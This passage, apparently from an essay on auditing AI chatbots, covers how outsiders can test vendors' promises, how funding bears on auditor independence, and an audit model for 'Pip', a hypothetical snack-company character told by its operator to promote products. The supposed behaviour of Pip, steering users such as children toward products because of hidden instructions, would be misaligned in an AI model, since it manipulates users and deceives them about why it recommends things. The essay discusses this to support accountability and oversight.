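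Outsiders can also test some public promises. Qiu and Mei record OpenAI's statement that ads in ChatGPT don't influence its answers. Anyone could check this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. Pip has no version without the snack company, so an outsider can count the product mentions but can't tell how many the company's instructions caused.

Funding complicates an auditor's independence. Common Sense Media's assessments come from an institute funded by philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates. The institute discloses this, says it has complete editorial independence, and completes its assessments whether or not companies answer its questions. Companies see the findings before publication and can correct facts but can't edit the text. These are good rules, though readers may still wonder about the products an assessor chooses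 not to examine. KORA's team says it has no commercial interest in its results, and it publishes its code, which lets critics check the work.

An outside auditor with access to internal documents would probably be best for Pip. The operator would hand over the prompt, the contracts and the success measures under a confidentiality agreement, and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The auditor would choose the scenarios and publish the failure rates without approval. The company could black out trade secrets, such as the name of an unreleased flavour, but not the fact that it had told Pip to promote one.

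Parents may not learn much directly from the audits that California's SB 1119 will require, since even the attorney general won't receive the reports automatically. A snack company that wants parents to trust its character Pip would have to publish its report voluntarily.
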